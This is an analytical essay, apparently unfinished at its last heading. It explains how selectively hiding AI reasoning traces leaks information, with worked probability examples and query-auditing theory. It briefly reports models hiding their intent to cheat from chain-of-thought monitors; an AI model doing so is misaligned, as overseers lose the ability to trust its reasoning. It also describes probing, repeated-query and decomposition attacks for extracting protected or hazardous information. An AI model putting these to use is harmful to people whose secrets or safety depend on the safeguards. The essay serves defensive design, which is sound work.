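# How withholding an AI system's reasoning on some queries leaks information about it

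## How AI providers show, summarize and hide reasoning

Many AI language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer a question. The companies that run these models rarely show users all of this reasoning. Instead, they summarize it, remove passages, or withhold all of it. If the decision to withhold reasoning depends on its content, a user who notices that something was withheld can learn something about the hidden text.

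In February 2025, the AI company Anthropic introduced the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), it undertook to show the model's reasoning in raw form, except for potentially harmful material on subjects such as child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons, which it would encrypt. When part of the reasoning was encrypted, the user saw the notice "the rest of the thought process is not available for this response". Suppose a user asked why farmers can safely keep a common fertilizer in a barn for years, and the model showed all its reasoning. The user then asked why a warehouse of the same fertilizer once blew up. The answer was again a harmless mix of chemistry and history, but the reasoning broke off partway and the notice appeared. The user could infer that something in the second piece of reasoning had triggered a safety system, and could guess the subject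 fairly easily from the published list.

### The trace, the answer and the summary

A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it generates to work out an answer. The model generates the trace as ordinary output, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and then generates the answer using the trace as input. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation as of late November 2026, the model typically uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail.

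Traces read differently from answers because companies train them differently. Anthropic did not apply its usual character training to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, and warned users that they would find it more detached in tone and sometimes wrong or half-baked. A trace is also an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic reported in the same announcement that models very often make decisions based on factors they never mention in their reasoning. Someone who recovered a hidden trace would therefore not necessarily learn why the model gave its answer.

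A summary is a separate text from the reasoning it summarizes. For Claude, a different model from the one the customer called writes the summaries. A summary can include material that the answer leaves out, even on a trivial question. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developer documentation from June 2026, gives an example in which a model is asked for the capital of France. The model answers in one sentence that it is Paris, but according to the summary, it also considered mentioning the city's history, art and culture.

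### Forms of withholding

A withholding rule is the procedure that a person or a piece of software follows to decide whether to show a given trace in full, summarize it, remove parts of it or hide it entirely. The rule for Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced selective withholding, meaning that users saw the full trace on most queries but saw only part of it or none of it on a few. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold reasoning rarely, and only where the potential for harm was high.

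Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells access to Claude, and a March 2026 version of its *Thinking encryption* describes how flagged reasoning was handled. When a safety system flagged the model's reasoning, Anthropic encrypted some or all of it and returned the encrypted part as a separate item labelled "redacted_thinking", alongside any readable reasoning and before the answer. The customer's software sent the item back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypted it so that the model could continue with its earlier reasoning intact. The label is a redaction marker, a visible sign that something is missing at that point. AWS suggested that developers tell their users that some reasoning had been encrypted for safety reasons, but also said they could filter out the redacted items and display the rest. Developers therefore always saw the marker and decided whether end users saw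 it too.

With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic stopped returning the full reasoning trace in readable form. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, customers receive a summary and an encrypted copy of the full trace.

It is less clear whether the selective redaction ended too. AWS states that Claude 4 models "do not produce redacted thinking blocks". But in its documentation from late November 2026, Anthropic still tells developers that they might receive such blocks when parts of the reasoning are "safety-redacted", and that their software must handle them. The documentation's table of models no longer includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the warning is unlikely to be only for that model. Anthropic may have kept the text for compatibility, or some newer models may return the blocks.

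None of the three large American providers now returns a raw reasoning trace through the developer interfaces (APIs) described here, which customers' programs use to send requests to a model. Their defaults differ, however. *Gemini thinking*, from June 2026, covers the third provider, Google.

| Models | Source and date | By default | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, February 2025 | Raw trace when extended thinking is on, flagged parts encrypted | No fuller version |
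| Claude 4 models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic, November 2026 | Summary when thinking is on | Empty field |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and newer Claude models | Anthropic, November 2026 | Empty field | Summary |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, June 2026 | No reasoning text | Summary |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | Google, June 2026 | No reasoning text | Summary |

An empty field is a reasoning item that appears in the response but contains no text. Anthropic recommends this setting for applications that do not show reasoning to users, mainly because the answer starts to arrive sooner. If a customer keeps the default, no query returns any reasoning, which is blanket withholding. Turning summaries on produces something close to a consistent-summary policy, under which every query returns a summary of the same form and none returns the raw trace.

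Reasoning summaries are sometimes missing. Google warns developers that this may happen when a request was too simple to need much reasoning, or when the reasoning consisted of images. Recent Claude models can skip reasoning on an easy request, and then no reasoning item appears. These documented gaps depend on the difficulty of the question or the kind of content involved, not on whether the reasoning was sensitive. An outsider who sees one missing summary may still struggle to tell whether it was left out for one of these reasons or because the reasoning was sensitive.

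The same model's reasoning can also be more visible in one product than in another. According to the August 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Thinking*, summaries are on by default in Agent Studio, a web console, but developers who use the API must request them. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from the summer of 2026, a user reported that the paid API returned paragraphs of summary for a GPT-5.6 model, while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, returned only headings for the same model.

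Whatever reasoning the provider displays, it usually also sends the customer's software a sealed reasoning block, which is an encrypted copy of the trace. In many setups the provider keeps no record of the conversation, so the customer's program resends the whole history with each message. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the program stores the block unread and sends it back, and the provider's servers decrypt it. Anthropic and Google put the block in a field called a signature. OpenAI supplies it on request to customers who work without stored conversations. When the reasoning field in a Claude response is empty, the response still contains a complete encrypted copy of the missing text. OpenAI also reports the number of reasoning tokens, which varies with the hidden text.

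### Why providers withhold

Anthropic says it encrypts reasoning traces to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another, usually a weaker model on a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor does it without permission. A trace is more useful to such a competitor than an answer alone because it records the intermediate steps, which the new model can learn to imitate. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes reasoning traces as a prime target and notes that companies typically obscure them.

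In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Earlier that month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to a US House of Representatives committee, TechInformed reported. These are accusations by commercial rivals, although Anthropic says that it traced each campaign through network addresses and request records, in some cases with corroboration from industry partners. Anthropic and the Forum object on safety as well as commercial grounds, arguing that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

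A separate concern, hazardous content, led to the notice in the fertilizer example. A model may need to think about how an attack works to write a benign answer, so Anthropic chose to leave such passages in the reasoning but hide them from the user. The company also worried that people could study visible reasoning to design better jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

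A trace can also contain other people's secrets. A model working as an agent may read emails, customer records or configuration files and repeat parts of them in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page on its 2026 models, acknowledges that reasoning blocks can contain private information that isn't visible to someone inspecting a transcript. On four of those models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can now use it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials in hidden reasoning from logs that developers had shared publicly.

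Publishing a model's reasoning can also reveal hidden instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, says that OpenAI may insert messages to steer a model, and that developers building on the model may not know these messages exist. Developers also give the model instructions that their users do not see. A model that reasons about whether a request complies with an instruction will often restate the instruction in its reasoning trace.

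OpenAI had a further argument when it introduced its o1 reasoning models in September 2024. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) it goes roughly as follows:

- If a chain of thought is legible and faithful, the company can monitor it, for instance for signs that the model is manipulating a user.
- For that to work the model must be free to write what it "thinks", so the company cannot train the trace to comply with policy or to please users.
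- A trace without that training may contain unaligned material, which OpenAI does not want to put directly in front of users.
- OpenAI therefore keeps the raw trace hidden and shows a summary.

OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought, and conceded that the decision had disadvantages. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning, and he was unhappy with the policy. A year later, the *Model Spec* still gave unaligned content and competition as the reasons.

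Evidence supports the middle part of this argument. OpenAI monitored frontier models for cheating on their tasks and found that they often stated their plan outright in the reasoning trace. It also found that strong supervision of the trace could teach models to hide their intention and keep cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) maintains that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

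The last step, from an unpolished trace to a hidden one, is weaker, because monitoring gives a company good reason not to clean up the trace but does not by itself require secrecy. Anthropic showed the public an unpolished trace in February 2025. That August, OpenAI released two models for anyone to download and run, with readable traces that it had deliberately put under no direct training pressure. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) only advised developers to filter, moderate or summarize the traces before showing them to users. Monitoring might require secrecy if models that learned in training that their thoughts would be displayed began to conceal some of them. Anthropic raised that possibility in 2025 and called it much more speculative than its other concerns.

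These reasons favor different policies. The trace of a harmless algebra problem is as useful for distillation as any other, so a company worried about copying has cause to hide every trace. Hazardous passages, private data and hidden instructions appear in only some traces, so a company worried only about those will be tempted to hide the affected traces and show the rest. Hiding a trace then indicates that it contains such material.

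### What an observer might want to learn

An observer here is anyone who sees a system's outputs and tries to infer what its provider withheld. An inference attack means working out hidden information from what the provider shows and from the pattern of what it withholds, even if the observer is only curious.

The most obvious thing a user might try to learn is the content of one particular trace. The user with the fertilizer question might want to know whether the missing passage was about how the explosion happened or how to cause one.

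Another observer may want to learn the withholding rule itself more than the contents of any single trace. They could send dozens of slightly different questions about fertilizer and note where the reasoning starts to disappear. Knowing the rule would help them phrase requests that don't trigger the safety system and interpret every later notice that reasoning was withheld.

An observer can also try to infer the model's abilities or instructions from when its reasoning is withheld. If reasoning is withheld on hard questions about a dangerous technique but not on easy ones, that is some evidence that the model knows the technique. If it is withheld whenever a certain company's name comes up, the observer may suspect a hidden instruction about that company.

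Finally, the secret may be about someone outside the conversation. Suppose an AI office assistant with access to personnel files shows its reasoning when a worker asks about most colleagues, but withholds it for one. Without seeing that colleague's file, the worker now has reason to think it contains something sensitive. The colleague may never find out that anyone asked.

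## What an observer learns from withheld reasoning

Consider again the worker whose office assistant shows its reasoning about most colleagues but hides it for one. The worker's suspicion rests on a short argument:

- Whether the assistant hides a reasoning trace depends on what the trace says.
- The worker knows, or can guess, roughly how it depends.
- Therefore the decision to hide a trace is evidence about what it says.

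If both premises are true, the conclusion follows from ordinary probability. When a rule hides sensitive traces more often than harmless ones, a hidden trace is more likely to be sensitive than one picked at random.

### Whether the premises hold

An observer who saw a notice that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning had been hidden could infer what it was probably about, because the safety system flagged the reasoning itself and Anthropic had named the main subjects it looked for. Anthropic aimed to hide reasoning only rarely, which was good for users but made each notice more informative, because the system hid few harmless traces along with the dangerous ones.

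In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected about 10,030 English prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics that R1 censored, after filtering out any that other models considered unsafe. On these prompts R1 produced an empty reasoning trace, usually followed by a stock answer favorable to China and in 2.7% of cases by a refusal. The trace was empty because R1 generated no reasoning, not because anyone removed it, but a user who saw it was in much the same position as one who sees a redaction marker.

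An empty trace was a weaker sign of refusal in particular. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined 300 responses from a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, balanced between refusals and other answers. The trace was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the empty traces came with a refusal. If exactly half the responses were refusals, an empty trace should raise an observer's estimate of a refusal only from 50% to 60%. A trace containing text is stronger evidence against a refusal and should lower the estimate to about 10%.

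Some of the other empty traces came with short, harmless answers, and some with longer answers that matched official Chinese positions. An empty trace may therefore be a better sign of a sensitive topic than of a refusal. But Naseh and colleagues found almost no empty traces in the same 70-billion-parameter version, so the pattern may depend on how people run the model.

A missing reasoning trace may reveal only limited information, because observers rarely know the rule for withholding it. Providers do not publish their safety classifiers, and a trace can be missing for ordinary reasons, such as an easy question.

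Observers can often work out the rule that determines when reasoning is withheld. Rager and colleagues tested an automated search on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers had published the 36 topics covered by its safety training. Within 1,000 prompts, the search found 31 of them (86%) from the model's behavior. When asked directly to list its forbidden topics, the model gave 77% of them. The study looked at topics the model refused to discuss, but a similar search could map a rule for withholding reasoning.

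*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) assumes that an attacker knows how a system's filters work. The researchers argue that such details are unlikely to stay secret for long and that developers tend to choose from a few standard tools. They also showed that an attacker may not need exact knowledge. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a filter that blocked output resembling its training data, and the details of the filter were not public. The researchers tested whether Copilot would reproduce code added to a popular project on different dates. With the filter on, it could reproduce all the tested code added after October 2021. That code could not have been in the training data, so they concluded that GitHub had last collected data at about that time.

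An observer can also practice on the public version of a model by giving it made-up secrets and recording how its output changes. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, did this with eight commercial models, instructing each to protect a number. They trained a decoder on the models' replies to harmless requests, then tested it on replies from conversations with new secrets. None of the models revealed the number when asked directly, but in the best result, on Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder recovered a full four-digit secret 82% of the time.

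The leak was largest in the models that most consistently avoided the protected value in their other output. Longer confidentiality instructions increased it: the decoder got about 5% of Opus's digits right with a terse instruction, below the 10% expected from guessing, and 64% with a long one. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable about secrets of four or more digits, and a general instruction to be discreet, which named no particular value, left nothing for the decoder to recover.

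The objection has some force, because an observer who guesses the rule wrongly can draw the wrong conclusion. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), discuss a puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says b. Only a and c could now survive, but a's chance of surviving depends on how the jailer chooses a name when b and c are both going to die. If he tosses a coin, a's chance is still 1/3. If he always says b when he truthfully can, a's chance rises to 1/2. Under that second rule, the jailer says c only when b is the survivor, so if he says c, a will certainly die.

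A message conveys only its literal content if the speaker was equally likely to send it in every situation where it is true. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition is rather rare. A notice that reasoning is unavailable could accompany any trace, so its literal content rules out none of them. By their test, an observer learns nothing from the notice only if the withholding rule is equally likely to hide every trace.

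Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found something like the jailer problem in language models. They gave a model a secret word, asked it to write a story, and had a guesser, normally the same model, pick which of two stories went with the word. When they told the models not to reveal or hint at the word, the guesser was right 64% to 79% of the time for five of the seven models. They then told the models to avoid any theme associated with the word. Claude Opus 4.6, hiding the word "patience", wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. The guesser picked the right Opus story only 25% of the time, so the opposite choices would have been right 75% of the time. The stories still carried information about the word, but to use it, a reader had to know that the writer was avoiding the word's themes.

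With hidden reasoning the direction is rarely in doubt. Providers have little reason to hide harmless traces while showing sensitive ones.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider handles 1,000 queries, and 50 of them produce traces that touch on a protected subject. The withholding rule hides 90% of those traces and mistakenly hides 2% of the other 950.

| | Withheld | Shown | Total |
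|---|---|---|---|
| Protected subject | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Anything else | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Before seeing the provider's decision, an observer who knows these rates should think there is a 5% chance that a given trace is protected. Bayes' rule says how to revise that estimate once the trace turns out to be withheld:

P(protected | withheld) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 0.70

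This is the same as dividing 45 by 64 in the table. The notice raises the probability from 5% to about 70%. If the provider showed the trace, the probability falls to 5/936, or about 0.5%. A user who can see the trace can simply read it, but the lower figure matters to someone who knows only whether it was shown, such as a manager with a log of these decisions.

The calculation is often easier in odds. The odds that a trace is protected start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The rule is 45 times as likely to hide a protected trace as another one (90% against 2%), so a notice multiplies the odds by 45, giving 45 to 19. This multiplier, the likelihood ratio, depends only on the rule. The final probability also depends on how common the protected subject is. If only 5 queries in 1,000 touched on it, a notice would raise the probability from 0.5% to about 18%. The hidden trace would probably still be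 harmless, but the observer would have learned just as much, measured by the change in odds.

A less accurate rule leaks less information. If the rule hid 10% of the harmless traces instead of 2%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 45 to 9, and a notice would raise the probability from 5% to 32%. But the rule would then withhold the reasoning on 95 harmless queries instead of 19.

In the same example, an observer who is unsure of the rule learns less from a notice. Suppose the observer thinks the provider is equally likely to use the rule above or to hide 6.4% of traces purely at random. The observer then expects the provider to hide 48.2% of protected traces and 4.2% of the others. A notice raises the probability of a protected subject to about 38%, which is much lower than the 70% for an observer who knows the rule, but still more than seven times the starting probability.

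### Measuring the leak in bits

Information theory offers a way to put one number on the leak. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an unknown, in bits. For a yes-or-no question where the probability of yes is p, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question whose answer is known has an entropy of 0. In the worked example, the observer wants to know whether a trace is protected. The probability that it is protected is 5%, so the entropy is about 0.29 bits. This is low because always guessing "no" would be right 95% of the time.

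Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces the entropy of another. To find it here, take the entropy that remains after each decision and weight it by how often that decision occurs:

- After a withheld trace (6.4% of queries), the probability is 70% and the entropy is 0.88 bits.
- After a shown trace (93.6% of queries), the probability is 0.5% and the entropy is 0.05 bits.
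- The weighted average is 0.064 × 0.88 + 0.936 × 0.05, or about 0.10 bits.

The mutual information is therefore about 0.29 − 0.10 = 0.19 bits per query. Knowing only whether the provider withheld the trace removes roughly two-thirds of the observer's uncertainty about whether the trace is protected. A label explaining why the provider hid the trace could reveal more.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information in this way to compare what models disclose. They count the answer, any visible reasoning and the model's probabilities for each word as possible sources of leakage. The measure applies to any signal, so a provider could use it to compare the leak from a redaction marker with the leak from a summary.

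The measure has a weakness, however, because it is an average. A notice raises the observer's suspicion from 5% to 70%, and their entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.88 bits because they are now less certain of the answer. Average entropy falls only because the other 936 decisions make the observer slightly more certain. The jump in suspicion matters to a colleague whose file contains something sensitive, but a provider that reports only an average leak per query could miss it.

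### What the rule reads and who wrote the query

The rule discussed so far depends on the trace, but some rules depend only on the query. A provider might hide the reasoning for every question that contains the word "fertilizer", whether the model then reasoned about tomatoes or explosives. Users learn nothing new about the trace from a notice that this reasoning was withheld. Those who know the rule could have predicted the decision from their own query, and those who don't know it learn only something about the rule.

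A notice that reasoning was withheld can reveal a query's topic to someone who did not write the query. Suppose an employer sees a log that omits the questions but records which responses had their reasoning withheld. If the employer knows about the fertilizer rule, they can tell from each notice what an employee was asking about.

| | Observer wrote the query | Observer has not seen the query |
|---|---|---|
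| Rule reads only the query | Learns nothing about the trace beyond what the query already suggests | Learns about the query, and so indirectly about the trace |
| Rule reads the trace | Learns about the trace | Learns about both |

A provider concerned only about what its own users can learn might prefer a rule that decides whether to withhold reasoning based only on the query. Such a rule is somewhat less accurate because it cannot detect when a harmless-looking question leads the model to hazardous reasoning, and it will also hide a lot of harmless reasoning.

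A rule based only on the query can also reveal a secret if someone used the secret to write the rule. Suppose the company with the office assistant lists the employees under investigation and hides the reasoning for any question that names one of them. The software checks only the name in the question, but a worker who sees the reasoning disappear for one colleague learns that the colleague is on a list and can guess what kind.

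### Repeated and paired queries

Users can usually ask more than one question, and a few well-chosen questions can reveal much more than a single notice.

An observer can compare two queries that differ in a single detail. The worker could ask the assistant the same question about two colleagues, changing only the name. If the assistant shows its reasoning for one and hides it for the other, the name probably made the difference. The worker could then keep the name and change the subject, for example from pay to sick leave, to find out which part of the file is sensitive. A single pair is rarely conclusive, because a language model generates a new trace each time, and the trace may contain something sensitive in one run but not in the next. The worker would have to ask each version several times.

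If the rule depends on a number, an observer can find it by repeated halving. Suppose a purchasing assistant hides its reasoning whenever a proposed price is above a confidential limit, and a supplier knows that the limit is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 1,000. The supplier first asks about a price of $500. If the assistant shows its reasoning, the limit is at least $500, and the supplier tries $750 next. If the assistant hides its reasoning, the limit is below $500, and the supplier tries $250. Each response cuts the remaining range roughly in half, so ten questions are enough to find the limit.

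No strategy can be much faster. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives a general lower bound: the number of queries must be at least the entropy of the secret divided by the average number of bits each query leaks. A limit between 1 and 1,000 has about 10 bits of entropy if every value is equally likely, and the assistant's decision to show or hide its reasoning can leak at most 1 bit. If the assistant randomly made the wrong decision 10% of the time, each decision would leak at most 0.53 bits, and the supplier would need at least 19 questions. Kaneko and Baldwin found in experiments on seven models that when attackers adapted each query to earlier replies, doubling the information leaked per query roughly halved the number of queries they needed.

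An observer can see through a provider's attempt to disguise its decisions with random ones by repeating a query, provided that the provider makes a new random choice each time. If the provider in the 1,000-query example still hides 90% of protected traces but now also hides half of the others, one notice raises the probability of a protected subject only from 5% to about 9%. But the observer can send the same query 20 times. The provider will hide the trace about 18 times if the subject is protected and about 10 times if it isn't. An observer who counts 15 or more hidden traces can put the probability of a protected subject at about 72%, slightly higher than after a single notice under the original rule.

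The provider could instead make one random choice for each query and repeat it whenever it receives the same query. The observer would then have to reword the question to get a new random choice, and to prevent this, the provider would have to recognize the reworded versions as the same question.

### Assembling a forbidden answer from permitted ones

An observer can combine ordinary answers in the same way. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" tries to make a model produce a particular forbidden output, for instance with a jailbreak. An "inferential adversary" asks questions the model is willing to answer and works out the forbidden information from the replies. Governments make a related claim, known as the mosaic argument, when they withhold documents that look harmless on their own.

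An inferential adversary can succeed partially, so Glukhov and colleagues measure how much the conversation strengthens the adversary's belief in the correct forbidden answer. Unlike mutual information, their measure ignores what the adversary learns about permitted answers.

In one set of experiments, each of two small models split multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into innocuous-looking parts, put these to a larger model with safety filters, and combined the replies. On the biology questions, this leaked about twice as much information as an automated jailbreak and triggered the filters less often. On the chemistry questions, the advantage was statistically significant for only one of the small models.

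Later work found the same weakness in stronger models. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote biosecurity questions that models with safety training refuse and that weaker models get wrong. Asking GPT-5 directly gave the right answer to 1.3% of the questions, while having a weak model split up the questions and combine GPT-5's replies gave the right answer to between 45% and 51%. Splitting helped most with the models that refused most often. Ordinary jailbreaks worked as well or better against some more permissive models.

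As a defense, Glukhov and colleagues propose replacing some replies at random with an empty one. The empty replies reveal nothing, because the system sends them at the same rate whatever the model would have answered. That satisfies the condition from the prisoner puzzle, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notices did not. But ordinary users can lose most of their replies. If the worst possible reply would leak ten times the acceptable amount, the system can let through only one reply in ten. The limit on total leakage grows with the number of questions, so a provider that wants to keep the total fixed has to answer a smaller share when it expects more questions. The paper proves that any defense which limits this kind of leakage must also limit how useful the model can be to people who want closely related information for good reasons.

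Another approach is to look at a user's queries together. Brown and colleagues recommend recording each user's past queries and blocking the user when the accumulated evidence suggests misuse. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extends this to attackers who spread their requests over many accounts, by pooling weak signals from different users.

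A filter that pools information from different people's queries can create a new leak. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can send queries designed to test such a filter and learn from the rejections what someone else has asked.

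## Withholding rules that reveal nothing

A refusal leaks information when it depends on something the observer cannot see. Database researchers studied this problem long before language models produced reasoning traces. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's *Simulatable auditing* (2005) described a class of rules whose refusals reveal nothing about the hidden data. The later journal version is titled *Denials leak information* (2013). The paper's test for such rules also works for rules that hide reasoning traces, but the rules that pass it hide a lot of harmless reasoning.

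### Query auditing

Suppose a company lets an analyst ask for statistics about salaries, such as the total or the highest in a department, but does not want the analyst to learn any individual's salary. One total may be harmless, but the totals for two groups that differ by one person reveal what that person earns. Query auditing is a way to prevent this. A program called an auditor checks each query together with the earlier ones, and either gives the true answer or denies the query.

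Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline from online auditing. An offline auditor checks whether a finished list of queries and answers exposed anything. An online auditor decides whether to answer each query as it arrives, so it can prevent an exposure, but only by denying queries.

The obvious way to build an online auditor is to work out the true answer, check whether it would expose anyone, and deny the query if it would. A more cautious auditor would deny any query whose answer could expose someone under some possible data, but that blocks many queries. Suppose each value is 1 if a patient has a disease and 0 if not. If the sum of two values is 1, it is safe to reveal, because the user cannot tell which patient is ill. But the sum could also be 2, which would show that both are ill, so the cautious auditor must deny every query for the sum of two values. Shmatikov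 presents this as a reason for the auditor to consider the actual values.

### Two denials that expose the data

Shmatikov's slides give two examples, from Nissim, of denials that leak information. In both, the user knows that the auditor denies a query only when the true answer would expose someone.

The first database holds three numbers, and a number counts as exposed if the user can work out its exact value. The user asks for the sum of all three and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor denies the query. The user can reason as follows:

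- The largest number cannot be below 5, because the three would then add up to less than 15.
- If the largest were above 5, say 7, the auditor could safely have given it. The numbers might be 7, 4 and 4, or 7, 5 and 3, and the user would not know which of the three was the 7.
- If the largest is exactly 5, all three must be 5, and the answer would expose them all.
- The auditor denied the query, so all three numbers are 5.

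The user learned as much from the denial as from the answer. By this point the auditor had no safe reply for these three numbers. It could have protected them only by also denying the query for other sets of numbers.

In the other example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and a number counts as exposed if the user can narrow it down to a range no wider than 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two numbers. If the sum were 60, the first number could be anything from 0 to 60, and the auditor would answer. The sum exposes the numbers only if it is at most 1, which puts both between 0 and 1, or at least 199, which puts both between 99 and 100. The auditor denies the query, so the user learns that one of these two cases is true.

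The user then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers. The auditor doesn't take its earlier denial into account. It gives the answer, 50, because that answer alone would leave the second number anywhere from 0 to 50. But if the second number is at most 50, the first two can't be near 100. Together, the denial and the answer show that the first and second numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

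An auditor that kept track of what its denials revealed would have had reason to deny the second sum. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) proposes an auditor that derives everything a denial leaks and takes it into account in later decisions. This would not have protected the three fives, because that denial exposed them immediately. According to Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, an attacker could use some previously proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

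### Simulatable auditing

An auditor is simulatable if a second program, the simulator, can reproduce its decisions to answer or deny queries without access to the database. The simulator receives only the new query, the earlier queries and the replies the user got to them. If the auditor makes random choices, the simulator must deny with the same probability.

The user has everything the simulator has. They could have run the simulator themselves and predicted the denial before asking, so the denial gives them no new information about the data. In symbols, let x be the hidden data and h the queries and replies so far, including the new query. For a simulatable auditor, P(denied | x, h) is the same for every x that fits h. Bayes' rule then gives:

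P(x | denied, h) = P(x | h) × P(denied | x, h) / P(denied | h) = P(x | h)

The last fraction equals 1, so the denial doesn't change any probability. This is the condition from the prisoner puzzle, applied to each query.

A simulatable auditor can still give unsafe answers. An auditor that answers every query is simulatable, because anyone can predict its decisions, but it protects nobody. A useful auditor must also never give an answer that exposes someone. If the true answer to a query would expose someone in even one database that fits the replies so far, the auditor must deny the query for that database. Because its decision cannot depend on which of the fitting databases is real, it must deny the query for all of them.

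Once a simulatable auditor has revealed that three numbers add up to 15, for example, it denies any request for the largest number, whatever the numbers are, because they could all be 5. If they are non-negative whole numbers, 136 combinations add up to 15, and revealing the largest number would expose only the three fives. With numbers between 0 and 100, the auditor has to deny even the first sum, because any two numbers might both be below 1, and their sum would then expose them. If the numbers are random and evenly spread, the chance of this is only 1 in 10,000.

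*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) presents a system called Angerona that applies this principle to yes-or-no questions. Angerona works out what the user would believe after a "yes" and after a "no", and denies the query if either answer would make the user too confident of a secret. In the paper's example, a researcher must stay less than 50% sure that any given patient has cancer. The researcher asks whether Alice has cancer. She does not smoke and has no parents in the database, so her risk under the model is 5%. A "yes" would break the limit, so Angerona denies the query whether or not she is ill.

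For 95 out of 100 patients like Alice, the true answer would be "no", which the policy allows. An auditor that looked at the diagnosis first would answer those 95 queries and deny the other five, and each denial would reveal a cancer diagnosis. Angerona therefore denies all 100. Losing the 95 permitted answers is a much bigger drawback than the computing time. After setup, the prototype checked a simple query in under 300 milliseconds, even with 100,000 patients.

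An auditor can answer some of the queries it would otherwise deny if it accepts a small risk. Kenthapadi's thesis also describes a probabilistic notion of compromise, to overcome limits of the all-or-nothing definition. For instance, an auditor might use the earlier replies to estimate how likely an answer is to expose someone, and deny only if the chance is above 1 in 1,000. It would then answer a query for the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 100, and the answer would expose the numbers once in 10,000 times. Its denials would still reveal nothing, because the user could make the same estimate.

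### Why random denials do not repair a leaky rule

A seemingly easier option is to keep the auditor that looks at the true answer and have it also deny some harmless queries at random, so that any denial could be a random one. For example, suppose three whole numbers add up to 15 and all 136 combinations are equally likely. The auditor always denies a request for the largest number when all three are 5, and denies it 10% of the time in the other 135 cases.

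One denial raises the probability of three fives from 0.7% to 6.9%. If the auditor makes a new random choice each time, the user can repeat the question, as in the 1,000-query example, and the probability rises to 43% after two denials and 99% after four. Reusing the first choice does not prevent this, because the user can instead ask for the smallest number, which exposes the data in exactly the same case. If the auditor makes a separate random choice for that query, a second denial again raises the probability to 43%.

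Denying more harmless queries at random weakens the signal but does not remove it. If the auditor denies every dangerous query and a fraction r of the harmless ones, each denial multiplies the odds that the query is dangerous by 1/r. The odds stay the same only when r is 1, which means denying every query of that kind, as the simulatable auditor does.

Random denials are safe when their rate does not depend on the hidden data. Glukhov and colleagues proposed a defense that replaces some replies with empty ones at a fixed rate. This defense is simulatable because a simulator can use the same rate.

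### Applying the test to reasoning traces

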